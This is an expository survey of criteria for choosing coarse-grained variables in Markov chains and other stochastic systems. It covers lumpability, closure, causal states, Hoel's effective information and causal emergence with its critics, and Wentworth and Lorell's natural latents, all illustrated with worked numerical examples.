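The three-state chain that was weakly but not strongly lumpable has a coarse variable that is computationally closed but not causally closed. States a and b form one block, and the probability of moving to c is 0 from a and 1/2 from b. The υ-machine must separate a from b because they give different probabilities for the next block. It must also separate a from c. Neither leads directly to c, but the probability of being in c two steps later is 1/8 from a and 1/4 from c. The υ-machine therefore has three causal states. In the long run, an observer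 who sees only the blocks needs two, one for {a,b} and one for {c}, so the coarse variable isn't causally closed. It is computationally closed because the ε-machine of the full chain has the three states a, b and c, and merging a and b gives the coarse machine.

Computational closure can fail badly. Rosas and colleagues describe a type of three-state chain in which hiding detail makes the best predictor larger.

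| Current state | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| c | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

States a and b have identical rows, so the full chain has two causal states, {a,b} and {c}, and a statistical complexity of one bit. Suppose an observer can only tell whether the chain is in a or in the block {b,c}. The longer the chain stays in the block, the more likely it is to be in c, where it tends to remain. The probability of a return to a is 3/8 after one step in the block, 3/10 after two and 15/56 after three, and it keeps falling towards 1/4. Each length of stay gives a different forecast, so each corresponds to a separate causal state. The coarse process therefore has two observed states instead of three, but it has infinitely many causal states and a higher statistical complexity, about 2.9 bits. Merging two causal states cannot produce infinitely many,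 so this coarse variable is not computationally closed.

### What "causal" means here

Causal states need not identify causes, despite their name. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their theory only in an extremely weak sense, which they trace to David Hume, where one kind of event regularly follows another. In a record of barometer readings and storms, for example, low readings predict storms and so belong to different causal states from high readings, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm.

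Rosas and colleagues state that causal states support claims about what would happen under an intervention only if the observations cover the whole system, or equivalently if the conditional probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. Otherwise the states are the best available predictors, and are causal only in the sense of Granger causality, a statistical notion based on whether one series helps predict another. The same qualification applies to causal closure. Few observers record a natural system completely, so for most data "predictive states" would be a more accurate name.

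### Why the criterion often merges almost nothing

Causal states preserve every predictable detail, whether or not anyone cares about it. Suppose we print the reading of a clock with 1,000 positions next to each symbol of the even process. The clock is independent of the symbols, but its next position is perfectly predictable, so the ε-machine grows from two states to 2,000 and its statistical complexity rises from 0.92 bits to 10.9.

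The forecasts must also match exactly. In a Markov chain that an observer sees in full, only the current state matters for prediction, so two states merge only when their rows in the transition matrix are identical. The hot and cold object has four different rows, so its causal states are the four microstates, with a statistical complexity of 1.81 bits and an excess entropy of 0.48 bits. The hot-cold split appears only if the observer records nothing but hot and cold, which gives two causal states, a complexity of one bit and an excess entropy of 0.19 bits. In an idealised gas with deterministic and reversible mechanics, different microstates always lead to different futures, so the criterion merges none of them and does not recover temperature from a full record of the molecules.

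Researchers have disagreed about whether causal states are macrostates at all. Wolpert and colleagues suggested that, in their framework, causal states correspond to the fine-grained level, because causal states evolve as a Markov chain. In *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014) replied that causal states are groups of trajectories, and so a compression by definition. The reply is correct about the definition, and for the even process, causal states reduce an unlimited past to a choice between two states. But if the data already consist of the full microstate of a Markov chain, there may be nothing left to compress, in which case the causal states are as fine-grained as Wolpert's group suggested.

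Crutchfield and colleagues mention two ways to get coarser variables. One is to accept some loss of accuracy in return for a smaller memory. The causal states are the limiting case where accuracy takes priority. The other is to predict only a coarse-graining of the future, which the υ-machine does without any loss. For the four-state object, it recovers the hot-cold split exactly if we predict only future hot and cold. But someone then has to choose the coarse variable to predict, so the theory no longer has the advantage of working without a candidate variable.

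## Effective information: does the coarse description have stronger causal links?

A coarse description can score higher than the detailed one on effective information (EI), whereas under lumpability, closure and causal states it can at best match it. Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced EI in 2003 to measure the causal influence of one part of a system on another. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi applied it to whole systems and found that some coarse descriptions had more EI than the detailed description, which they called causal emergence.

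### Determinism, degeneracy and size

EI is the mutual information between the current and next state when an experimenter sets all n states equally often:

EI = H(next) − average H(next | current).

*When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel's later paper on the theory, breaks this into parts:

determinism = 1 − average H(next | current) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next) / log₂ n

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

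Determinism is 1 if every state has a single possible successor, and 0 if every state leads to all n states with equal probability. Degeneracy is 0 if all successors are equally likely overall, and 1 if every state leads to the same one. Effectiveness, Hoel's term for determinism minus degeneracy, reaches its maximum of 1 only if every state has a single possible successor and no two states share one.

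At equal effectiveness, the factor log₂ n gives a description with more states a higher EI. A switch that turns a bulb on or off and a dial that sets a bulb to one of 256 brightness levels both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial has an EI of 8 bits.

### An eight-state chain

In Hoel's simplest example of causal emergence, states 1 to 7 each move to each of those seven states with probability 1/7, and state 8 always stays in state 8. If the experimenter sets all eight states equally often, all eight next states are equally likely, so H(next) is 3 bits. Knowing the current state leaves an average uncertainty of 7/8 × log₂ 7 = 2.46 bits, so EI is 0.54 bits.

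The coarse description groups states 1 to 7 into block A and puts state 8 alone in block B. Each block always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets the system to each block half the time, EI is 1 bit.

| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | log₂ n | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states; 1 to 7 move at random among themselves | 0.18 | 0 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Eight states; 1 to 7 all move to state 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 3 | 0.54 |
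| Blocks A and B, in either case | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is a variant without noise, in which seven states converge on one. Merging the seven states raises EI just as much, because it removes the convergence. The gap in EI between the two descriptions grows with the size of the system. If 999 states move at random among themselves and one always leads to itself, the detailed description has an EI of 0.01 bits, while the two-block description still has 1 bit.

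Hoel's method calculates EI for every partition and picks the partition with the highest value. Because the microstates in a block share its probability equally, every entry in the coarse transition matrix is a plain average over them. The microstates in a block can have different transition probabilities. In another of Hoel's examples, states 1 to 7 all differ in this way and the detailed EI is 0.81 bits, but the same two blocks give the highest EI, 1 bit. A larger example is a network of six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs are on. The network is deterministic, but many of its 64 states lead to the same next state as others, and its EI is 2.43 bits. The best coarse description has eight macrostates and an EI of 3 bits.

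Of the 15 partitions of the four-state hot and cold object, the one with every state separate has the highest EI, 0.66 bits. The closed hot-cold split and the badly unclosed split into {1,4} and {2,3} both have 0.19 bits, even though the second hid most of the useful predictive information from an observer. EI uses only the average chance of staying in the block from states 1 and 4, which is 1/4, so the difference between those states doesn't affect the score. Under the hot-cold split, the object stays in its block three times in four, which is just as predictable as leaving it three times in four.

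### Where the extra bits come from

In the eight-state chain, we use a different experiment at each level. At the micro level, we set all eight states equally often, which puts the system in A seven times out of eight. At the coarse level, we set A and B equally often, which gives state 8 half of the trials and each of the other states 1/14. We can calculate the information at both levels for both experiments.

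| How the experimenter sets the current state | Bits from the microstate | Bits from the block |
|---|---|---|
| Each microstate 1/8, so A has 7/8 and B has 1/8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Each block 1/2, so states 1 to 7 have 1/14 each and state 8 has 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Within each row, the microstates and the blocks have the same effective information, so merging alone adds nothing. The gain of 0.46 bits appears only when we compare the microstate value in the first row with the block value in the second.

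This holds for every chain because of the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If f assigns each microstate to its block, then

I(f(current); f(next)) ≤ I(current; next)

for any one distribution over the current microstate. Someone who knows the microstate can work out the block, so the block can't carry more information. A coarse description can have a higher EI only if its experiment weights the microstates differently.

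A partition into blocks of equal size can therefore never have higher EI than the full microstate. With equal blocks, setting the blocks uniformly also sets the microstates uniformly, so both levels use the same experiment and the inequality applies. The hot-cold split could not have had higher EI than the microstate, whatever its transition probabilities. Hoel gives another case where no gain is possible. If the rows of the transition matrix are rearrangements of one another and its columns have equal sums, the uniform distribution already transmits as much information as any distribution can.

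### Is the gain only a matter of normalization?

In 2017 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument against causal emergence in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, using the variant in which seven states converge on state 1. He called the whole effect "a normalization issue". In his view, a fair comparison must derive the blocks' weights from those of the microstates, and the coarse level then never has higher effective information.

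Hoel replied in the comments that the inequality is compatible with causal emergence, just as it is compatible with Claude Shannon's theorem on noisy channels. Shannon showed that a sender can transmit reliably over a noisy line by choosing a suitable code. The eight-state chain can be treated as such a line, with the current state as the signal sent and the next state as the signal received. A sender who uses all eight signals equally often transmits 0.54 bits per use. If the sender instead treats signals 1 to 7 as one message and signal 8 as the other, and sends each half the time, the line transmits 1 bit per use without error.

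The analogy is accurate, but it supports Aaronson on the point in dispute. A line's capacity, the most it can carry, is a property of the detailed transition matrix, and here it is 1 bit. A good code reaches this capacity but cannot exceed it. *When the map is better than the territory* itself gives channel capacity as the upper limit on what any choice of model can achieve. The coarse description helps an experimenter find a good set of interventions, but the detailed system could already carry that much information.

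Hoel also replied that if the weights had to come from the microstates, nobody could measure the causal influence of a computer's logic gates without first listing the computer's subatomic states. This is a good reason to weight macrostates independently in an experiment. Someone who tests a light switch tries "up" and "down" equally often, without asking how many arrangements of atoms count as each. But this doesn't make the two numbers comparable, since they come from different experiments. The physicist Jacques Distler, commenting on the same post, said that choosing a distribution over macrostates adds information that the microphysics does not determine. In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel (2021) attributed Aaronson's criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory.

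The two also disagree about what a higher score would mean. The 2013 paper assumed that an event has causes at only one level, so a higher-scoring coarse level would rule out causes at the detailed level. Aaronson finds this absurd. A rock falls both because someone let go of it and because spacetime is curved, and the best answer depends on who is asking. If causes can exist at several levels, EI ranks causal descriptions that can all be correct.

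### New causal powers or better explanations?

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) asked whether Hoel's causal emergence is really causal and whether it is really emergence. According to the summary in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Dewhurst argues that a higher EI shows that the coarse level offers a better causal explanation, not that it has new causal powers. In his view, the emergence is epistemic, meaning it concerns our knowledge of the system.

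Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, defends a stronger interpretation with the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The positions and velocities of all the air molecules would be enough to predict the reading. But while the room's temperature was necessary for that reading, the exact state of the molecules was not, since countless other states would have produced it too. Hoel concludes that the temperature is more tightly linked to the reading than the molecular state is, even though the molecular state determines the temperature.

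This disagreement matters little to someone choosing a coarse variable, because providing a better explanation is already a good reason to choose a variable. On Dewhurst's reading, however, the choice depends on what the investigator knows and can manipulate. The survey adds that no evidence favours a uniform distribution over others, and that EI requires the detailed dynamics and a coarse-graining scheme, but investigators rarely have both.

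The same issue arises in physics when a system is deterministic and reversible, so that every state has one successor and no two states share one. The microscopic description then has an effectiveness of 1 and the highest possible EI, log₂ n, so any description with fewer states scores lower. In the idealised gas where causal states merged nothing, EI would also favour the full list of positions and velocities over temperature. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes under these conditions. *When the map is better than the territory* leaves open whether fundamental physics meets them. Hoel argues there that even if it does, the theory would still help investigators choose a scale for systems whose finest level is unknown or hard to model, or that are subject to noise at the lowest level investigators can observe or manipulate.

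### Ambiguous interventions and skipped time steps

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) accept the aim of describing causes at several levels but find two faults in Hoel's method. One is that its interventions can be ambiguous. In the draft that went to reviewers, their example was HDL and LDL, two kinds of cholesterol with different effects on the heart. The effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind rises. Hoel's method removes the ambiguity by averaging over the microstates with equal weights, which one reviewer called totally arbitrary.

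For example, the three-state chain whose coarse version needed infinitely many causal states moves to a with probability 1/2 from b and 1/4 from c. If b and c form a block, an experimenter who sets the system to {b,c} could get either probability, depending on which of the two states the system is put in. The averaged matrix gives 3/8, which is wrong for both states.

The other fault is that coarse-graining and skipping time steps don't commute, so their order can change the result. Suppose we want the probability that the same chain, starting in {b,c}, is in state a after two steps. If we coarse-grain first and run the averaged matrix for two steps, we get 27/64, or about 0.42. If we run the detailed chain for two steps and then average, we get 3/8, or 0.375. The results differ because a chain that is still in {b,c} after one step is more likely to be in c, but the averaged matrix weights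 b and c equally at every step.

In the reviewer comments published alongside the paper, one reviewer partly defends Hoel by arguing that if merged states have effects that cancel out, the merged variable should have less causal power, so a search for the highest EI ought to reject it. The search does reject it in the three-state chain, where the partition into {a} and {b,c} scores only 0.01 bits and the full microstate scores 0.21, but this does not hold in general. Suppose state 1 in the eight-state chain instead moves to state 8 with probability 1/4 and otherwise behaves as before. "Set the system to A" is now ambiguous, since the chance of leaving A is 1/4 from state 1 and zero from the other six states. The two-block description still scores higher than the microstate, at 0.89 bits against 0.52.

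Another reviewer pointed out that causal models assume a cause has the same effect however it is brought about, so averaging over different cases, though often harmless, can be a problem for a theory of causes. Strong lumpability guarantees that this assumption holds for coarse-level effects. It also ensures that coarse-graining and skipping steps give the same result in either order. The original eight-state chain is strongly lumpable for A and B, so neither of Eberhardt and Lee's objections applies to it, but Aaronson's does.

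### A comparison across measures of causation

Looking for causal emergence in other measures of causation can help show whether it is specific to EI. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) examined more than a dozen measures, including ones based on the work of the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, the psychologist Patricia Cheng and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They found that nearly all of them combine the sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e, which is P(e|c), with its necessity, which is one minus the probability of e when something other than c happens. Ellery Eells's measure, for example, is sufficiency plus necessity minus one. Several measures that were thought to be different turned out to be identical.

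The study's 2022 preprint, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, describes the test, which uses a model with 16 microstates in two groups of eight. Every microstate always moves to the other group, so at the coarse level the system alternates between two macrostates with certainty. Comolatti and Hoel varied how noisy the microstate transitions were and how much they converged on the same targets. They applied each measure to a strong transition, a weak one and the average over all transitions. They also weighted the possible causes in three ways: equally, by how often the system visits each state, and by considering only states similar to the actual one.

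Every measure showed causal emergence in some conditions. The effect was largest where the detailed transitions were noisy and convergent, and stronger for weak transitions than for strong ones. A version with groups of unequal size gave similar results. Emergence was absent throughout only for overall EI with states weighted by how often the system visits them.

This exception is the case Aaronson described. When both levels use observed frequencies, EI becomes ordinary mutual information under a single distribution, so by the data processing inequality, coarse-graining cannot increase it. Comolatti and Hoel reply that mutual information is not usually considered a measure of causation, and that some individual transitions still showed emergence with the same observed frequencies. They conclude that EI is the most conservative of the measures they tested.

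The other measures can rise without any reweighting because they score single transitions, which are easier to predict at the coarse level. In the eight-state chain, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/7. If the experimenter instead sets one of the other seven states at random, state 2 follows with probability 6/49. Eells's measure is the difference, 0.02. At the coarse level, A always leads to A and B never leads to A, so the measure is 1 however often the experimenter sets each block. Much of the increase comes from counting seven possible outcomes as one.

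The study shows convincingly that causal emergence is not unique to EI. But the dozen measures are built from the same two ingredients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be. The model also makes the coarse level perfectly deterministic by design, so the coarse score starts at or near its maximum. Comolatti and Hoel compared the microstate with only one natural partition. They did not test whether the same partition, out of all the possible ones, would score highest on every measure, which is the kind of agreement that a search for natural variables needs.

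### Causal Emergence 2.0

In the 2025 revision of the theory, Hoel drops EI as the score and no longer looks for a single best level. The new score is determinism minus degeneracy, which the original theory called effectiveness. It equals EI divided by log₂ n, so a description no longer scores higher just for having more states. Hoel also offers a version based on sufficiency and necessity.

The analyst follows a path from the microstate through successively coarser partitions and records how much each step adds to the score. In the eight-state chain, one path merges states 1 and 2, then adds state 3 to the block, and continues until the block contains states 1 through 7.

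| Number of states in the description | EI (bits) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The total gain in effectiveness is 0.82, and about half of it comes from the last merger. Hoel calls such a system top-heavy. He measures how evenly the gains are spread by calculating the entropy of the steps' shares of the total, which he calls emergent complexity. It is 1.99 bits for this path, whereas six equal gains would give 2.58 bits.

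The new score detects cases that EI misses. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random among the states in its current group. The eight-state and two-group descriptions both have an EI of 1 bit, as is always the case when the groups are equal in size and merging loses nothing, but effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1. If the system instead always stays in the same state, effectiveness is 1 at both levels, so there is no gain.

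Hoel still recommends setting the states uniformly at each level but says that causal emergence no longer depends on it. In the eight-state chain, if we set every microstate equally often and give A and B the resulting weights of 7/8 and 1/8, both levels carry 0.54 bits. Dividing by log₂ n gives an effectiveness of 0.18 for the microstates and 0.54 for the blocks. Under the revised theory, the coarse description therefore scores higher even with the matching distributions that Aaronson demanded, although it carries no extra information. It scores higher because the same information is a larger fraction of what two states could carry than of what eight could. That fraction is a reasonable thing to value in a description, but using it is another choice of normalization. It also gives the light switch and the 256-level dial the same score of 1. Hoel breaks ties by preferring the description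 with more states, and he allows an analyst to bring the size factor back.

Coarse levels now add to the causal contribution of the microstate instead of excluding it, which removes the assumption that Aaronson rejected. Hoel also tests each partition by starting the detailed chain in every microstate in turn and comparing its movements between blocks with those of the coarse chain over five steps. He discards the partition if they differ at all. At the first step, this test is exactly the condition for strong lumpability, so the partitions that survive have neither of the faults that Eberhardt and Lee identified. Dewhurst's question remains open. Hoel allows that the uncertainty in scientific models might only reflect incomplete knowledge, but says that this could hold only for a model of the entire universe, where nobody could intervene from outside.

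Causal Emergence 2.0 filters variables with the consistency test and then scores the ones that pass. Hoel argues that lumpability and causal closure only identify valid compressions, and that a measure of causation has to determine what each one adds. This addresses the main weakness of closure, which accepts many variables and doesn't choose among them. But the score can still count against the intuitive variable. For the hot and cold object, the hot-cold split passes the consistency test but adds nothing by this measure, because its effectiveness is 0.19 and the microstate's is 0.33.

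### Scoring every partition

The result of the 2025 method depends on the chosen path. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) removes this dependence by scoring all partitions. A partition's contribution is its effectiveness minus the highest effectiveness of any finer partition whose blocks can be merged to form it. Partitions with a positive contribution form the system's emergent hierarchy. In one six-state example, the microstate scores 0.63, a partition into three suitable pairs scores 0.84, and a poorly chosen partition into three blocks scores 0.13.

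Jansma and Hoel also design systems with a chosen hierarchy, using cycles in which each state moves to the next with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. Merging a whole cycle gives a macrostate that always leads to itself, but merging only part of one simplifies nothing, so a system of several separate cycles has one emergent level, with one macrostate per cycle. They also grow networks of 40 states by adding states that connect preferentially to well-connected ones. These networks have too many partitions to check, so they search by repeatedly merging the pair of blocks that gives the best score. The hierarchies are most complex when the strength of the preference is near the value that produces scale-free networks, in which a few states have very many connections.

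They drop the consistency test because they found it did not significantly change their results. That may be true of the systems they studied, but dropping the test allows ambiguous interventions again. In the altered eight-state chain, where only state 1 can leave A, the two-block partition fails the test, yet its effectiveness is 0.89, compared with 0.17 for the microstate.

In the original eight-state chain, the emergent hierarchy contains at least 876 of the 4,140 partitions, although Jansma and Hoel describe such a hierarchy as a small subset of the possible descriptions. Every partition that keeps state 8 separate and merges any of the other seven scores higher than all the finer partitions beneath it, because effectiveness there depends only on the number of blocks. The two-block description contributes the most, 0.42, but an analyst who wants a single variable still has to add a rule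 for picking it.

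## Natural latents: can two observers translate the variable?

Lumpability, closure, causal states and effective information are all criteria for a variable based on how one moment relates to the next. Natural latents come from a question about two observers who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. The question is when one observer can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's.

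Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and disagree on one day in ten. Alice assumes that station 1 is always right and station 2 makes all the errors. Bob assumes the reverse. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every pair of reports, so they can't use the reports to find out who is right. But Alice's "true weather" always matches station 1's report and Bob's always matches station 2's, so someone who knows Bob's variable still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

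The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy famous. Wentworth and Lorell call Alice's and Bob's hidden variables latents. They ask what conditions Alice's latent must satisfy to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

The observations come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, which here are the two reports. A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once its value is known:

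I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.

Everything that one part reveals about the other is then contained in Λ. Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate.

A latent is redundant if each part determines it alone:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, to the extent that any small patch of the picture reveals it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

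When a condition fails, the quantity that should be zero gives the error in bits. Neither Alice's latent nor a constant is a natural latent, because each satisfies one condition exactly but fails the other. Alice's latent has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, because the second report doesn't fully determine it. The constant's mediation error is 0.53 bits, which is all the information that the two reports share.

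### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if M mediates between the parts and R is redundant, then M determines R. If it did not, someone who knew M would still be uncertain about R and could remove that uncertainty by looking at either part. Both parts would then share information that M lacks, so they would not be independent given M, which contradicts mediation.

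Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a shorter proof that uses only entropy and mutual information. The same reasoning covers approximate cases:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

For someone who knows M, the remaining uncertainty about R is at most M's mediation error plus R's two redundancy errors.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so by the theorem, every other mediator determines it and it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same parts must determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values.

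So for given parts, at most one variable passes. A constant and the full microstate satisfied closure in every system, but here a constant passes only if the parts are independent, and the full microstate only if each part determines the other. Functions of a good variable fail too. If temperature is the natural latent for two chunks of gas, then the parity of the temperature, rounded to the nearest degree, is redundant but doesn't mediate.

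### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and both of their latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. Then Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, every mediator determines it by minimality, so the guarantee holds. Conversely, if the guarantee holds, Alice's latent must be a function of any mediator Bob could use as his latent. X₁ is itself a mediator, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can't reveal anything more about it. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. The weather station example shows what happens when this condition fails.

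The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise it could be a constant. A commenter on the online version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper pointed out that a constant is a function of anything Bob might use, so it would always translate but explain nothing.

The guarantee also covers translation in only one direction. If Alice's latent is the temperature of a gas and Bob's is the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk of it, Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not the reverse. Translation in both directions is guaranteed only if both latents are natural.

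### When an exact natural latent exists

Redundancy requires that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call the equality f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) a deterministic constraint. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the parts satisfy such a constraint and are independent given the shared value.

Suppose the two stations now report more detail, with these probabilities for each pair of reports.

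| Station 1 | Station 2: light rain | heavy rain | cloudy | clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy rain | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudy | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Clear | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The stations always agree on whether the day is wet or dry, and the details are independent, so the wet-dry label is a natural latent and contains the one bit that the reports share. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* draws larger tables with the same structure and applies them to a field of tulips and sunflowers, where species is the natural latent between height and colour. According to the guide, such a latent is natural only relative to a dataset, so the model would have to change if someone painted all the tulips blue.

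Correlated parts can have an exact natural latent only if some combinations of their values never occur, which is why the table needs zeros. If two reports can occur together, f₁ and f₂ must give them the same label. If every pair can occur, all the reports must share one label, so the latent is a constant, and a constant mediates only if the parts are independent. This rules out most noisy measurements, which can produce any combination of values.

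Approximate natural latents are more common than exact ones. If the stations' wet-dry labels differ on one day in a hundred and the details remain independent, no exact natural latent exists, but station 1's label still mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of only 0.08 bits. If the wet-dry labels instead always match, but the details also match on three days in four, the label is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of 0.19 bits.

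### The median of 1,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example of an approximate case. Carol has a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The first batch determines its own median exactly, while someone who sees only the second batch is uncertain about the first median by 0.058 bits on average. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. The bias can be estimated from a batch to within about 0.03 either way, so the first median is in doubt for roughly 6% of possible biases, and for those the uncertainty is about one bit.

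The theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows the bias can be about the first median. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound includes the larger redundancy error twice, which gives about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately, as in the inequality above, gives 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

However, the median is not a natural latent, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and the median captures less than one bit of that. For a finer summary, we could divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and record which one contains the first batch's proportion of heads.

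| Number of intervals | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Finer intervals capture more of what the batches share, but they make the second batch less likely to fall in the same interval as the first. Longer batches don't remove this trade-off. With ten times as many flips, the intervals could be about three times narrower, but the errors would be about the same size. They would be a smaller fraction of the shared information only because that information grows with the number of flips.

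Wentworth and Lorell call the bias of a die an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. That is reasonable if "approximate" means that the errors are small relative to the information the batches share, but the errors do not become small in bits.

### Latents that include noise

An older definition of natural latents used a weaker form of redundancy, in which neither part adds anything about the latent for someone who has seen the other:

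I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = 0 and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = 0.

The latent can then contain random noise that neither part reveals. In the table of weather reports, the wet-dry label combined with an unrelated coin toss would pass. Latents of this older type are called stochastic, and those that the parts determine are called deterministic. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* explains that a stochastic natural latent is guaranteed only to be a function of Bob's latent plus independent noise.

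A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a temperature that affects whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. If each observation gives nearly all the information about the temperature that the other gives, temperature can be an approximate stochastic natural latent even though neither observation determines it. Wentworth replied that the deterministic version would probably just distinguish temperatures at which the mirror fogs from those at which it doesn't.

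In the exact case, whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one, the label of the block. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof that this also holds approximately contained an invalid step. Lorell (2026) proved it in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* with the help of language models, and the proof checker Lean verified the proof. For two parts, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Others soon lowered the factor to 96, showed that it can't be below about 1.95, and extended the result to more than two parts.

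Even a factor of 96 is too large for many practical purposes, since a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error below about one bit. The actual factor can be much smaller. Carol's coin bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit, and the 16-interval version has a deterministic error of about 1.3 bits.

### What the guarantee assumes

Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions for X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. This is hard for two learners with different data or abilities. The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth acknowledged in the discussion of the paper that they don't always tolerate small disagreements about the observations. A variant based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis, does tolerate them.

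The two observers must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. If the parts are two single flips of Carol's coin, the bias still mediates between them, but each flip reveals little about it. Two batches of 1,000 flips would each give a good estimate of the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts for this reason, and because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows. The theorem takes the division as given, so an argument that different minds will share a latent also needs a reason for them to divide the world the same way.

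Bob's latent must account for all of the dependence between the parts. But Bob could predict the weather reports correctly without a latent, using a model in which one station copies the other with occasional errors. The theorem would then apply only if someone treated one of the reports as Bob's latent.

The theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's could be very hard to compute. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

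### A criterion that needs no dynamics

An analyst has to know how a system moves from one state to the next to apply lumpability or effective information, but not to apply the definition of a natural latent, which contains no transition matrix or time step. The parts can be patches of a single photograph or distant chunks of a gas, and the latent is a coarse-graining of each part separately.

When no natural latent exists, the criterion doesn't identify a second-best variable. Condensation, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, instead scores latent variable models using ideas from data compression (explained in Harwood 2026, *Condensation*).

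Natural latents can also concern dynamics, when the parts are the same system at different times. Wentworth and Lorell consider a Markov chain that almost certainly conserves one component of its state over T steps while thoroughly mixing the rest. The conserved component then has the same value in the first and last states, and those states are nearly independent given that value, so it is approximately a natural latent between them. If the parts are instead the whole past and the whole future of a process, the causal state of the past is one of the mediators.

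## What has been proved about which criteria imply which

Theorems link lumpability, closure and causal states closely, reach natural latents only in a special case, and hardly constrain effective information at all.

### Four notions of a closed level

*Comparison between different methods of level identification* (Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) compares four definitions of a closed coarse description of a Markov chain. Jost, a co-author, summarises the definitions and results in *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015).

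| Notion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Informational closure | For someone who knows the current macrostate, the microstate adds nothing to the forecast of the next macrostate |
| Observational commutativity | It makes no difference whether an observer lumps the states and then watches the coarse process, or watches the detailed process and then lumps what happened |
| Commutativity | Some rule for the macrostates alone gives the same result as running the detailed process one step and then coarse-graining |
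| Markovianity | The coarse process is a Markov chain |

Informational closure, the strongest of the four criteria, implies both Markovianity and observational commutativity. Observational commutativity implies commutativity, but Markovianity does not. For deterministic processes, informational closure and both forms of commutativity are equivalent.

Closure implies Markovianity by an identity from Atay and colleagues, which splits the one-step gap into memory and a remainder. Neither part can be negative, so if the gap is zero, the coarse process has no memory beyond its current state.

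The converse is false. The weakly lumpable three-state chain has a Markov coarse process in the long run, but its gap is 0.25 bits. In a chain of coin tosses that Rosas and colleagues adapt from the 2014 comparison, the microstate provides one bit.

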